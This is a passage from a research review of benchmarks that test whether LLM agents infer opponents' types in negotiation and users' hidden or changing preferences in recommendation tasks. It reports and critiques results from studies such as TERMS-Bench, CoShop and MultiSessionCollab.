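More accurate estimates didn't always lead to more agreement. Adding remarks to the Bayesian model reduced its error and raised the rate of full agreement from 56% to 62%, although agreement among at least five parties fell slightly. But the LLM's direct estimates, which were almost as accurate as the best method's, led to full agreement only half as often, and less often than making no explicit estimate. The offers-only model had the largest error but did far better than the direct estimates.

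Konishi and colleagues suggest that their method did well because its accuracy was more even across the parties. Its errors ranged from 99 to 217, compared with 96 to 238 for the LLM's direct estimates. That difference is small, and the offers-only model had the most uneven errors, from 112 to 324. Another possible explanation is that the Bayesian models update their estimates by a fixed rule, while an LLM that estimates the scores afresh may give inconsistent estimates from one round to the next. An average error wouldn't show this inconsistency. The agents may also have used the estimates badly, and this experiment can't separate that effect from the quality of the estimates.

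The study covers one scenario and one LLM, and it counts agreements without reporting how much each party gained from them. A party can make agreement more likely by finding a package that suits everyone or by accepting less for itself, and only the first requires a good model of the others.

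## Do language models misread opponents or misuse what they know?

An LLM that gets a poor deal may have misjudged its opponent, or it may have judged correctly and bargained badly. Suppose the supplier from the previous section's example learns that the buyer cares most about delivery. If it offers fast delivery and keeps the price at $100, the deal is worth 0.9 to the supplier and 0.6 to the buyer. If it also cuts the price to $80, the deal is worth only 0.6 to the supplier and 0.75 to the buyer. A supplier that cuts the price may know the buyer's priorities perfectly, in which case better inference wouldn't help it.

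Two studies from May 2026 try to separate these failures. Both give LLMs information about the opponent and measure whether this improves their bargaining.

### TERMS-Bench: an opponent with a known type

In TERMS-Bench, an LLM bargains over a single price between $0 and $100 for up to ten rounds. A program decides the opponent's every offer, acceptance and exit, and GPT-5.2 only puts those decisions into words. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain that this design lets them compare what the LLM believes with the opponent's actual limit, urgency and stance.

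The opponent concedes by the same rule as the slow bargainer in the earlier example. With each offer, a neutral seller of average urgency closes 26% of the gap between its current price and its limit. If its limit were $40, it would drop from $80 to about $70. A conciliatory seller closes 36% of the gap and an aggressive one 16%. More urgent sellers concede faster, and sellers concede less when the LLM has been making large concessions.

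The opponents come in six families. The LLM doesn't know which one it faces.

| Family | How it bargains | What its wording reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mostly according to its type | Its stance |
| Taciturn | As Candid | Nothing, always neutral |
| Expressive | Reacts strongly to the LLM's concessions | Its stance |
| Strategic | As Expressive | Nothing, always neutral |
| Stochastic | With noisy prices | Its stance, but unreliably |
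| Adversarial | Hard, and 80% have an aggressive stance | Nothing, always pressing |

Stance matters because the best tactics depend on it. In the Candid family, a conciliatory opponent is more likely to accept an LLM's offer if the LLM has held firm, while an aggressive opponent is less likely to. In the Expressive family, an aggressive seller of average urgency stops conceding if the buyer raises its offer by $10 a round.

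Each of 13 LLMs played the same 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller. In a third of them, no price suited both sides. In another third, a deal was possible and the opponent was under extra time pressure. In one negotiation, Claude Opus 4.6 was selling and could accept no less than $49.60, while the buyer would pay up to $82.60. Claude opened at $88, came down to $83 and then $79, and the buyer accepted. That gave Claude $29.40 of the $33 surplus, or 89%.

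### Deals, surplus and beliefs

High deal rates hid the wide differences in surplus mentioned earlier. The table shows nine of the models and a simple rule that moves 30% of the way to its own limit with each offer. Belief error is the average of three scores, each from 0 to 1: the error in estimating the opponent's limit, as a share of the price range; the error in estimating its urgency; and a Brier score for its stance.

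| Agent | Feasible deals closed | Share of surplus | Belief error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.686 | 0.218 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 0.660 | 0.229 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.639 | 0.271 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.606 | 0.228 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.601 | 0.212 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.531 | 0.242 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 | 0.247 |
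| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.189 | 0.251 |
| 30% rule | 99.9% | 0.387 | none |

Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs of all 13 models but came ninth in surplus, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the least accurate and came fifth. In the hardest group of negotiations, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B won the largest shares despite having the two highest belief errors. Accuracy may still help somewhat, since the two models that won the most surplus had the second and third lowest errors. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between belief accuracy and surplus is about 0.36, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

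The average error doesn't show what the models misjudged. Gemini's high average error comes from misjudging urgency, while its error about the limit was ordinary. For most models, the error about the limit was between $11 and $13, or about half the width of the zone of possible agreement, which was typically about $25.

These models misread their opponents, at least on stance, where their beliefs were close to guesswork. An agent that gave each of the three stances a probability of 1/3 would have a Brier score of 0.333 on this scale, and the ten models with published scores ranged from 0.324 to 0.364. Their top guess was right 39% to 46% of the time, while always guessing "aggressive" would be right about 41% of the time because of the Adversarial family.

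Zhang and colleagues also report that every frontier LLM's average belief error stayed flat or rose over the ten rounds of negotiation. Selection may explain part of this, because easy negotiations end early and only the difficult ones remain in the later averages. But if the models were learning much from each offer, we would expect the error to fall at least somewhat.

Patience may explain more of the differences in surplus than inference does. Under the published rules, a neutral seller of average urgency that opens at $80 with a limit of $40 would ask for about $43 by its tenth offer if the buyer held firm. The buyer could get that price without knowing the seller's type, though from the fifth round the seller may walk away if the buyer's offer is still below the seller's limit. In one set of negotiations where the LLM was the seller and made the first offer, GLM-5.1 averaged 5.0 rounds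 and won at least 75% of the surplus in the deals it closed, while Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro averaged 2.1 rounds and won 55%.

The impossible negotiations show that a model can also succeed without understanding its opponent. The 13 models played 7,800 of them, and only one ended in a deal. But Claude Opus 4.7 walked away from just 7.5% of those it played, and in the rest the opponent left first.

### Three gaps: inference, uncertainty and control

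To find out why the models fell short, Zhang and colleagues had some of them play under three conditions and compared the results with a reference policy:

1. The LLM plays normally and has to infer the opponent's type.
2. Each round, the LLM also receives a summary of the exact Bayesian belief, including the average and likely range of the opponent's limit and the probability of each stance.
3. The LLM receives the opponent's true type.
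4. A reference policy, calculated by working backwards from the last round, plays in the LLM's place.

The *inference gap* is how much more the LLM earns in the second condition than in the first. The *uncertainty gap* is the further gain from knowing the true type. The *control gap* is how far the LLM still falls short of the reference policy when it knows the type. The three gaps add up to the LLM's total shortfall.

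The table gives each gap as a share of that total. Zhang and colleagues state most of these shares, and the rest follow because each row must add up to 100%. The last column adds the second and third gaps.

| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control | Shortfall left after receiving the correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% | 106% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% | 82% |
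| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% | 99% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini struggles to use an opponent's true type even when it has it, while stronger models struggle mainly with deciding under uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.6 has a mix of problems.

The meaning of the uncertainty share depends on whether the reference policy knows the true type, and the paper is inconsistent about this. Its technical appendix describes a policy that acts on the Bayesian belief and never sees the type, although it directly sees the tone and posture behind each message. Elsewhere the paper calls the same policy a "full-information oracle". The scores fit the appendix better, because the published averages imply that the reference won roughly 90% of the surplus, while GPT-5 won 97% in a separate test when it knew the true type.

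The names of the gaps can be misleading if the reference doesn't know the type. In the earlier example, the seller's product costs $60 and the buyer's limit is equally likely to be any multiple of $10 from $80 to $150. Suppose the seller can make one offer and always plays safe unless it knows the limit.

| Condition | Price asked | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Plays normally | $80 | $20 |
| Receives the correct belief | $80 | $20 |
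| Learns the buyer's limit | The limit | $55 |
| Reference policy, acting on the belief | $110 | $31.25 |

The total shortfall is $11.25. The inference gap is zero, the uncertainty gap is $35 and the control gap is −$23.75. The control gap is negative even though this seller's only mistake is choosing a poor price for a correct belief, which most people would call a failure of control. This happens because a seller that knows the limit easily beats a reference that doesn't.

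That probably explains Claude Opus 4.7's −31%. When it knew the type, it had more information than the reference. The reference also uses a simplified grid of types and prices, so it isn't a perfect upper limit.

The last column of the earlier table is therefore a better guide to misuse. Once an LLM has the correct belief, its remaining shortfall comes mostly from how it uses that belief. This remaining shortfall was at least 82% of the total for all four models. Some of it may not be misuse, because the reference also has exact information about how each type behaves. An urgency value of 0.7 is of little use to an LLM without information about how urgency affects concessions.

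GPT-4o-mini's −6% means it did slightly worse with the correct belief than without it. Extra information can't make an ideal agent do worse on average, because the agent can ignore it, so either the summary distracted the model or the difference is due to chance.

A model can also have a small inference gap even when it infers its opponent's type poorly. Claude Opus 4.7's beliefs about its opponents' stance were barely better than guessing, but correcting those beliefs closed only 1% of its shortfall.

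### Revealing the opponent step by step

Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini increasing amounts of information about the opponent, with 720 negotiations at each level. The table shows the share of surplus each model won when it saw the opponent's prices and actions but not its messages.

| What the LLM knows | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 55.8% | 20.1% |
| The rules the opponent follows | 61.0% | 16.5% |
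| The rules and the opponent's family | 60.8% | 14.1% |
| The above, plus urgency and stance | 63.6% | 14.5% |
| The above, plus the limit | 96.7% | 18.2% |

The bottom row gives the clearest evidence of misuse. An LLM that knows its opponent's limit only has to offer a price just inside it. GPT-4o-mini reported the type almost perfectly in this condition but still won less than a fifth of the surplus. In a typical failure from the main test, it was selling with a minimum price of $30.90 to a buyer who would pay up to $51.60. It opened at $90, received one counter-offer and ended the negotiation.

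GPT-5's results are harder to interpret. By the fourth row its belief error had fallen from 0.240 to 0.037, but its surplus had risen only about eight percentage points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that inaccurate beliefs weren't what held it back. But the error is an average of three parts, and the researchers had given GPT-5 two of them. An average of 0.037 could still include an error of up to 0.11 in the limit, or $11, which is about what other strong models had when they were given no extra information. So GPT-5 may have known no more than before about the limit, the part that matters most for setting a price.

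The jump to 96.7% shows that GPT-5 can use a limit it knows for certain. A negotiator normally has only a range of likely limits, and this result doesn't show whether GPT-5 can choose well in that situation.

### Worse deals from informative wording

Candid and Taciturn opponents bargain by the same rules and differ only in their wording, and the same is true of Expressive and Strategic opponents. Comparing an LLM's results within each pair therefore shows how well it uses what the opponent says. Wording that reveals the opponent's stance should help the LLM, or at worst make no difference.

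All 13 models won less surplus when the wording was informative, by between 0.009 and 0.072. For nine models, the difference was too large to attribute to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly remarks lead the models to concede too much and that pressure makes them bargain erratically.

Removing the opponent's messages altogether had a similar effect. In negotiations where a deal was possible, Claude Opus 4.6's share of the surplus rose from 0.670 to 0.706 and Grok 4.20's from 0.588 to 0.630. Their deal rates hardly changed, so they got better prices. GPT-4o-mini made a small gain in this test but did slightly worse without messages in most steps of the previous one.

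The effect was weaker in a more realistic version based on the price histories of 831 Amazon products. The models saw a description of each product and its usual price. Informative wording still made 8 of the 11 models do worse, but usually by a smaller margin. A known market price may be a more reliable guide for a model than the opponent's tone. The models ranked in much the same order in both versions (correlation 0.90).

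### Telling one side what the other wants

TERMS-Bench covers only price, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Cosentino and colleagues tested negotiations in which both sides could gain by trading one term for another. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery, model, interior and warranty. The weight each side gave to each term was drawn at random. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B for both sides, and the researchers repeated them with DeepSeek-R1.

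In some negotiations, one or both sides received a list of the other's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible. Each condition had 100 negotiations. Utility ranges from 0 for the worst permitted contract to 1 for the ideal one. It is averaged over the negotiations that ended in a deal, except in the last two columns, which also include failed negotiations as 0.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal | Buyer, counting failures | Seller, counting failures |
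|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.63 | 0.36 |

When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer's utility rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. The seller's loss is only 1.7 times its standard error, so chance is a more plausible explanation for it.

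When failed negotiations are counted, the buyer's gain disappears because more negotiations ended without a deal, and the seller's loss grows to about 0.07. The failure rates are noisy, though. When neither side knew anything, 13% of negotiations failed in the first experiment and 5% in the second. The safest conclusion is that the information didn't help the seller.

The informed agents did mention the right priorities. Another LLM read their written reasoning and checked whether the preferences they attributed to the other side were among that side's five strongest. Accuracy passed 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation for informed buyers and rose more slowly for sellers. Since these agents had the list in their prompts, this shows that they noticed it, not that they could have inferred it. Agents without the list did worse but still beat chance.

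Sellers tended to move their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers tended to move away from what they thought the seller wanted. When the two sides preferred different options for the model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its choice 63% to 91% of the time. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior did not get a higher price in return. The price was within $1,000 of what it was when the buyer gave way.

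Cosentino and colleagues also checked whether agents that made a concession gained on their own top priorities in the same turn. They usually gained nothing or lost, and the side with extra information tended to do worst. A gain of zero isn't necessarily a mistake, because an agent that opens by asking for everything it wants can't improve on that later. Its best course may be to hold firm on its priorities and concede on the rest. Negative gains are better evidence of poor bargaining, as is the failure to get a higher price.

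In 123 deals for a sedan, the final price depended strongly on the first price anyone proposed and only weakly on how much either side cared about price. The researchers didn't vary the opening price, so they can't show that it caused the final one, but the pattern fits agents that make small adjustments to the first number they see.

To test whether the agents did poorly because they weren't thinking in terms of trades, the researchers required both sides to fill in a template before every offer. Each side had to state what it would give, what it wanted in return and the resulting package. Among informed agents, the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no closer to the Pareto frontier. In one example, each side proposed a sensible trade, but the two proposals conflicted.

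Information made the deals more efficient. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the average distance from the Pareto frontier fell from 0.084 to 0.053. The agents evidently used what they knew to find contracts that suited both sides better, but the informed side couldn't reliably use its knowledge to its own advantage.

### Why might an LLM fail to use what it knows?

One possible explanation is that developers train LLMs to be helpful, so a model that learns what someone wants tries to provide it. The accommodating sellers and the losses from informative wording fit this explanation. But the buyers in the car negotiations ran on the same model and did the opposite. In TERMS-Bench, 12 of the 13 models won more of the surplus per deal as sellers than as buyers. A general habit of pleasing people can't explain all of these results, although a model may have learned that sellers in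 particular should please their customers. Neither study compared the same model before and after its training as an assistant, which would test the explanation more directly.

A model's stated beliefs may also have little effect on its decision. TERMS-Bench requires each reply to give the decision, price and message before the belief, so a model could choose a price and then fill in a plausible belief. That would explain why Grok's accurate beliefs didn't earn it more, but not why supplying the correct belief before the decision helped so little. In Qiu and colleagues' flight task, Gemma also still chose badly after receiving the reference's belief in words. Turning probabilities into a good offer seems to be a separate skill from estimating them.

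Perhaps the models would exploit the information if the prompt told them to. This can't fully explain the TERMS-Bench results, because that prompt tells the model to infer the opponent's type and maximise its own expected utility. It is more plausible for the car negotiations, where a model might read the buyer's "critical" preferences as requests to meet. The template, which asked for something in return for each concession, didn't help, but it didn't tell the informed side to use its information for its own benefit.

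Better instructions can still make a large difference. When Zhang and colleagues used a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt after reviewing the results, GPT-5's surplus score rose from 0.674 to 0.776, closing 38% of the gap to the reference policy. The new prompt consisted mostly of general advice, such as opening aggressively, conceding in small steps and holding firm near the end. Because it added little guidance on reading the opponent, the improvement again suggests that tactics were a large part of the problem.

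People may have the same weaknesses. *PieArena* (2026) reports that GPT-5 matched or outperformed business-school students who had taken a semester of negotiation training and been coached just before the task. So a model that falls short of a calculated reference policy may still bargain as well as trained people. The study compared only outcomes, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 understood its opponents any better than the students did.

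The models in both studies are no longer the strongest available. TERMS-Bench tested models such as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Cosentino and colleagues used two open models from 2025. Newer models may use information better, since GPT-5 could exploit a known limit while GPT-4o-mini could not. Progress in acting under uncertainty is harder to predict, because the newer Claude Opus 4.7 won slightly less surplus than Claude Opus 4.6 and gained less from being given the correct belief.

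## What do tests of recommendation and decision-support agents show?

Someone who asks an agent for a restaurant or an investment plan usually wants it to know what they like, so the agent rarely fails because the user is bluffing. When it succeeds, it is still hard to tell whether it learned the user's preferences, because it may have recommended something that suits nearly everyone or had many tries.

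### Finding out what a user has left unsaid

Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, tested whether LLMs can discover preferences a user hasn't mentioned. One LLM plays a user who answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing. The assistant under test asks one question per turn. After each answer, it writes a complete response outside the conversation, and an LLM judge checks whether it satisfies all the hidden preferences. The assistant succeeds as soon as the judge approves a response and fails if the turns run out. GPT-4o played both the user and the judge. The assistants were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two open models with 7 billion parameters.

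The assistants played 20 Questions, answered personal questions and summarised texts. In one example, a user who avoids spicy food asked for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question, and Qwen 2.5 7B asked about them in its fifth, after questions about regional dishes and festivals.

The paper reports success rates from 32% to 98%. These two figures match averages over the four assistants in the question-answering task. The table lists these averages by topic and by number of hidden preferences.

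| Topic | One preference | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| Personal finance | 83% | 76% | 81% |
| Pet ownership | 86% | 76% | 69% |
| Travel and restaurants | 83% | 44% | 39% |
| Shopping | 62% | 42% | 32% |
| Average | 82% | 67% | 62% |

Going from one preference to three lowers the average score by 20 percentage points, mostly because the scoring rule requires a response to satisfy every preference. If the assistants satisfied each of the three preferences independently, and as often as they satisfied a single one, they would satisfy all three 59% of the time. They actually did so 62% of the time, so the drop isn't evidence that they learned each preference less well.

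The topic matters more, with medical questions averaging 95% and shopping questions 45%, probably because a careful medical answer already suits most people. Mistral 7B satisfied all three preferences in 93% of its medical conversations, and it asked fewer than two questions on average in the successful ones. It can hardly have asked about each preference, so its answers probably satisfied some of them by default. A test in which the assistant answered before asking anything would have shown how often this happened.

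In 20 Questions, assistants did much better when there were fewer candidates. Success averaged 82% when the assistant knew the topic, such as fruit or landmarks, and 40% when it didn't. For animals, success fell only from 85% to 79% without the topic, because most assistants began by asking whether the object was a living thing. For landmarks, it fell from 86% to about 25%.

An assistant can also succeed in this game by guessing. It makes a guess after each of up to 20 questions, and each topic has only 20 objects. The researchers got the objects by asking GPT-4.1 for examples, so they are probably common ones. If the topic were fruit, an assistant that ignored every answer and named 20 common fruits would find many of them. Success is therefore weak evidence of inference when the assistant knows the topic, and better evidence when it doesn't, because there are then far too many objects to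 list.

Mistakes by the judge can also inflate the scores. Three other LLMs checked GPT-4o's judging in the question-answering task and rated it as following its instructions in only 74% of conversations. If a judge wrongly approves 5% of bad responses, an assistant that never writes a good one will still pass about 40% of ten-turn conversations.

In the summary task, the researchers also tried a user who could comment on each draft. GPT-4o-mini's success rate on patent documents rose from 64% to 100%, so it could write a suitable summary once told what to change. Its earlier failures may have come from asking the wrong questions or from ignoring preferences it had heard, since comments on drafts can correct both. In the question-answering task, the assistants' most common errors were discovering a preference and then neglecting it or applying it only partly.

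For the PrefDisco benchmark, Li and colleagues scored a generic answer, an answer written after questioning the user, and an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences, so they could see whether asking had helped. Personalising an answer often made it fit the user's preferences worse. The LLMs asked only 1.42 questions on average, although they had up to five turns.

### Users who don't yet have a preference

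These tests assume that users can state their preferences if asked, but *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that they often can't. Someone buying their first hiking boots can't say how deep the lugs on the sole should be if they have never heard of lugs.

Their model of such users, CoPref, uses a distinction from economics between three kinds of feature. The agent must do something different for each kind before the user can form a preference.

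| Kind of feature | Example | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Price or size | Ask about it |
| Experience | Whether a film builds tension slowly | Show an item that illustrates it |
| Credence | Viscose or lyocell fabric | Explain it |

The simulated user starts with a few preferences and adds one whenever the agent takes a suitable action. Asking about an experience or credence feature has zero expected information gain, however much the feature matters to the final choice, because every type of user would reply "I don't know".

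The researchers tested this idea with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature. They then stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% after reading an explanation. Any written preference counted, so the study shows that people often want help, but not that the help gave them a lasting preference.

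CoShop, the benchmark built on this model, has 100 simulated users for each of three categories, clothes, films and books. Each user's target is the last item a real customer bought or rated highly. The agent talks to the user for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of 27,000 to 39,000 items and writes a report recommending five. The user picks one, relying only on the preferences they have formed by then. The table shows how often users picked the target.

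| Agent | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Popularity and lucky guesses can't explain these successes. Simple programs searched with the user's initial preferences and recommended either random results or the most popular ones, and they succeeded at most 1% of the time. The failures are harder to interpret, because the score counts every other item as wrong, even one the user might have liked just as much.

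Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94% over the three categories when it received all the preferences at the start, compared with 28% in the normal test, so poor searching was not the main problem. Scores also depended heavily on the kind of user. GPT-5.2 averaged 57% when users could answer any question about their preferences, and 28% when some features required examples or explanations.

The agents rarely gave users the help they needed. The median number of explanations was zero for all five agents. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm something users had already made clear, and it ended 37% of its conversations after two turns. In 35% of GPT-4.1 mini's conversations, the user asked for more detail about an item and the agent repeated what the user already knew. No agent helped users form more than 54% of their preferences on average.

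To test whether this caused the failures, the researchers replaced the agents' descriptions of example items with complete ones from the catalogue. GPT-4.1 mini's users then formed 61% of their preferences instead of 44%, and its accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. This is good evidence that users' undeveloped preferences were part of the problem. The gain may be smaller for people, who are less likely to read a description covering dozens of features.

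An agent also has to use what the user has learned. On clothes, users formed 54% of their preferences with GPT-4.1 mini and 46% with GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 found the target more often. It also looked up about 190 items per user before writing its report, compared with 40 for GPT-4.1 mini. Past ratings were no substitute for conversation. When the researchers gave them to GPT-4.1 mini and gpt-oss-120b, accuracy fell in all three categories.

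CoShop's results depend on how it classifies features. If a customer chose a feature more often than its frequency in the catalogue would predict, the benchmark treats it as a search feature. It treats rare features, and those the customer chose less often than expected, as credence features. By this rule, an author's name needs an explanation for all 100 readers in the book task, although most readers can name authors they like. The benchmark shows that current agents serve users like these badly, but the sweater study is only limited evidence that real users are like them.

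*AcCoRD* (2026) complicates online shopping in other ways. Some of its simulated users want something that isn't available and mention an alternative only after the agent fails to find their first choice. Others have preferences about unusual options that they wouldn't think of unless prompted.

### Learning from a record of choices

Kim and colleagues tested decision support without conversation, using simulated customers with a hidden aversion to risk and to disappointment. They showed an LLM how a customer had divided 0, 1, 5, 25 or 125 past budgets between two assets, then asked it to recommend how to divide 25 new ones. Because the budgets were new, the LLM couldn't succeed by repeating an earlier choice. The researchers also knew the best division of each new budget, so they didn't need an LLM judge.

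When GPT-5 had seen none of a customer's past choices, it recommended spending everything on the cheaper asset, which gives the highest average payout. How well this default works depends on the customer. Suppose the customer has $100 and the assets cost $2 and $5 a unit. Under the study's formula, a customer with typical preferences should buy about 36 units of the cheaper asset and 6 of the other. The default is 50 and 0, which is 43% off by the study's measure of distance. But a customer who minds risk very little and enjoys the chance of a big win should buy almost exactly 50 and 0, so the default is right for this customer even though GPT-5 has seen none of their choices.

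After five choices, GPT-5's recommendations for the typical customer were on average less than 5% away from the best division. Without data, it was much further off, which is strong evidence that it learned something from the choices. Early on, however, GPT-5 copied the pattern of a single choice so literally for some customers with low aversion to risk that it recommended spending nearly everything on the more expensive asset. Both assets are equally likely to pay out, so this recommendation is worse than the default for any customer.

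For most types of customer, GPT-5's error was about the same after 125 choices as after five. This could just mean that the error was already small, as it was for the typical customer. To find out what the model had learned, the researchers calculated which preferences would best explain its recommendations. For the typical customer, the implied aversion to risk moved towards the true value as the data grew, but the implied aversion to disappointment stayed near zero.

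The true value for this customer was only 0.1, so the mistake was minor. But GPT-5 also failed to learn aversion to disappointment for most other types. For customers with low aversion to risk who did mind disappointment, its recommendations settled near an even split across a wide range of prices, even after 125 choices.

Gemini improved mainly for customers who strongly disliked disappointment, while Claude learned both preferences for most types. Three standard machine-learning methods also improved consistently with more data. For most customer types, one of these methods reduced the customer's loss after 125 choices to less than a twentieth of what it had been after five. The choices therefore contained enough evidence to learn from, and GPT-5's failure came from the model itself.

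One remedy is to use the LLM only for the starting belief. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), an LLM estimates what a user would pay for each feature, and a separate program updates this estimate by Bayes' rule as the user makes choices. Asking the LLM to predict choices directly from past choices was never significantly more accurate than this method, and was up to 18 percentage points less accurate.

### Learning over many sessions

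An assistant used every day has more time to learn about its user. *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with a simulated user who brings a new problem to each session and has three lasting preferences about how the agent should help, such as ending with the key points. The user keeps a draft answer that the agent can't see, and updates it only when a reply is both useful and in the preferred style. If a reply breaks a preference, the user says so. The test therefore measures whether the agent remembers and applies what the user has told it, more than whether it can infer an unstated preference.

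Agents with a memory generally solved more problems and needed fewer corrections. But the benefit depended on good notes. Qwen 2.5 7B solved about 1% fewer problems with a memory than without one. After the researchers trained it to write better notes, it solved 3.4% more.

In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark to test learning from *weak rewards*, rough signals of whether the user was satisfied. A program scans the user's next message for words such as "thanks" or "redo" and turns them into a score between −1 and 1. The agent, VARS, stores the user's preferences as notes. It uses the scores to adjust two sets of numbers for each user, one kept across sessions and one reset each session. These numbers help it decide which notes to consult.

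Six agents, all based on Llama 3.1 8B, each worked with 60 simulated users for 60 sessions. The users had an average of 43 preferences.

| Agent's memory | Problems solved | Ran out of turns | Tokens written by user |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% | 194 |
| A summary of each session | 54.4% | 28.8% | 208 |
| None | 54.3% | 29.2% | 233 |
| Full history | 52.4% | 31.4% | 214 |
| Relevant notes, without learned numbers | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188 |
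| All notes | 50.9% | 33.4% | 227 |

The agent with no memory solved almost as many problems as VARS, so success in this test depends mostly on how well the LLM solves problems. A tester who saw only VARS's 55.2% success rate could easily credit it to personalisation. The benefit of learning is clearer in users' effort, since VARS's users wrote 17% less than users of the agent with no memory. But effort can mislead too, because the agent whose users wrote least also ran out of turns most often.

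The advantage of VARS over simple session summaries is less certain. The difference in problems solved could easily be chance (p = 0.28). Hao and colleagues report that with VARS, sessions ran out of turns significantly less often (p = 0.046) and the user wrote significantly less (p = 0.021), but they used one-sided tests, which look only for improvement. Two-sided tests would double these values and put the first above the usual threshold of 0.05.

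VARS also didn't solve more problems as it gained experience. Its success rate in the last 30 sessions was 54.1%, slightly below its overall average, though the later problems may have been harder. There is also little direct evidence that the learned numbers captured users' preferences. Users who had revealed similar preferences ended up with only slightly more similar permanent numbers (correlation 0.04).

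Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PrefIx*, tested whether agents can pick up preferences that users only hint at. Each simulated user had one of 31 preferences about how an agent should work, such as how often it should ask for confirmation. Four LLMs performed tasks with and without a sample of earlier interactions containing hints. With the sample, the rating for how well the agent matched the user's preference rose from 3.28 to 3.88 out of 5 (18.5%). Ratings of the user's experience rose by 7.6%, and the agents used their tools slightly more accurately.

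The agents that received the sample were also told to infer the user's preferences, so the instruction could account for part of the gain. Giving them the same instruction with a different user's history would separate the effect of the instruction from that of the sample, much as the scrambled profiles did in *UXBench Pro*. The four LLMs also served as the judges. Individual judges were unreliable, but their average scores were fairly consistent and agreed reasonably well with those of five human raters on a small sample.

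### Preferences that may have changed

Remembered preferences can mislead an agent when the user's tastes change. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells the assistant that she likes savoury food, later talks about trying out bakeries in her area, and finally says that sweet things have grown on her. Her preference for savoury food is first *established*, then *uncertain*, then *revised*. The agent has to work out from her remarks whether the preference it remembers still holds.

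The researchers distinguish five strategies: acting on the remembered preference, asking for information, checking that the preference still holds, offering options without committing, and adjusting to new evidence. They asked people to choose between replies in 500 conversations. People favoured acting on the preference 90% of the time when it was established, but less than 10% of the time when it was uncertain or revised.

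Eight LLMs then took a test with 250 simulated users and about 25,000 turns in five languages. They either wrote their own reply or chose one of four replies, two of which used an acceptable strategy. The table gives their average results.

| State of the preference | Own reply used an acceptable strategy | Chose an acceptable reply | Own reply mainly acted on the old preference |
|---|---|---|---|
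| Established | 83% | 90% | 83% |
| Uncertain | 37% | 82% | 59% |
| Revised | 48% | 84% | 52% |

The models could usually recognise a suitable reply but often didn't write one. When told which strategy to use, they carried it out in 95% of turns. Giving them an accurate record of the user's preferences had almost no effect, just as correct information didn't ensure good decisions by the negotiators in TERMS-Bench.

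Tests of the internals of four open models support the same conclusion. Probes identified the state of the preference 80.5% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, but removing or strengthening that signal barely changed the strategy. Dey and colleagues then trained the models to connect the signal to the strategy. The models' average score on replies they wrote themselves rose from 48% to 66.5%, compared with 55.5% for the best ordinary training method.

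The overall scores should be compared with the score of a policy that ignores the user. An agent that always checked whether the preference still held would score 0% on established preferences and 100% on the other two states, for an average of 67%. That is higher than the average of seven of the eight LLMs, with only GPT-5.4 doing better at 73%. Only the breakdown by state would show that such an agent ignores the user.

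### The designs compared

Kim and colleagues' design gives the clearest evidence of learning because it tests the same LLM with and without the user's choices and scores it on new decisions. The table compares the other designs with this one. The fourth column gives each test's closest equivalent to a *no-feedback baseline*, the score of the best policy that ignores everything the user does.

| Test | Hidden quantity | Feedback and score | Comparison without learning | What else could affect the result |
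|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsaknakis and colleagues | An object, or one to three preferences | Answers to questions; a judge approves any response | None | Generic answers, repeated attempts, errors by the judge |
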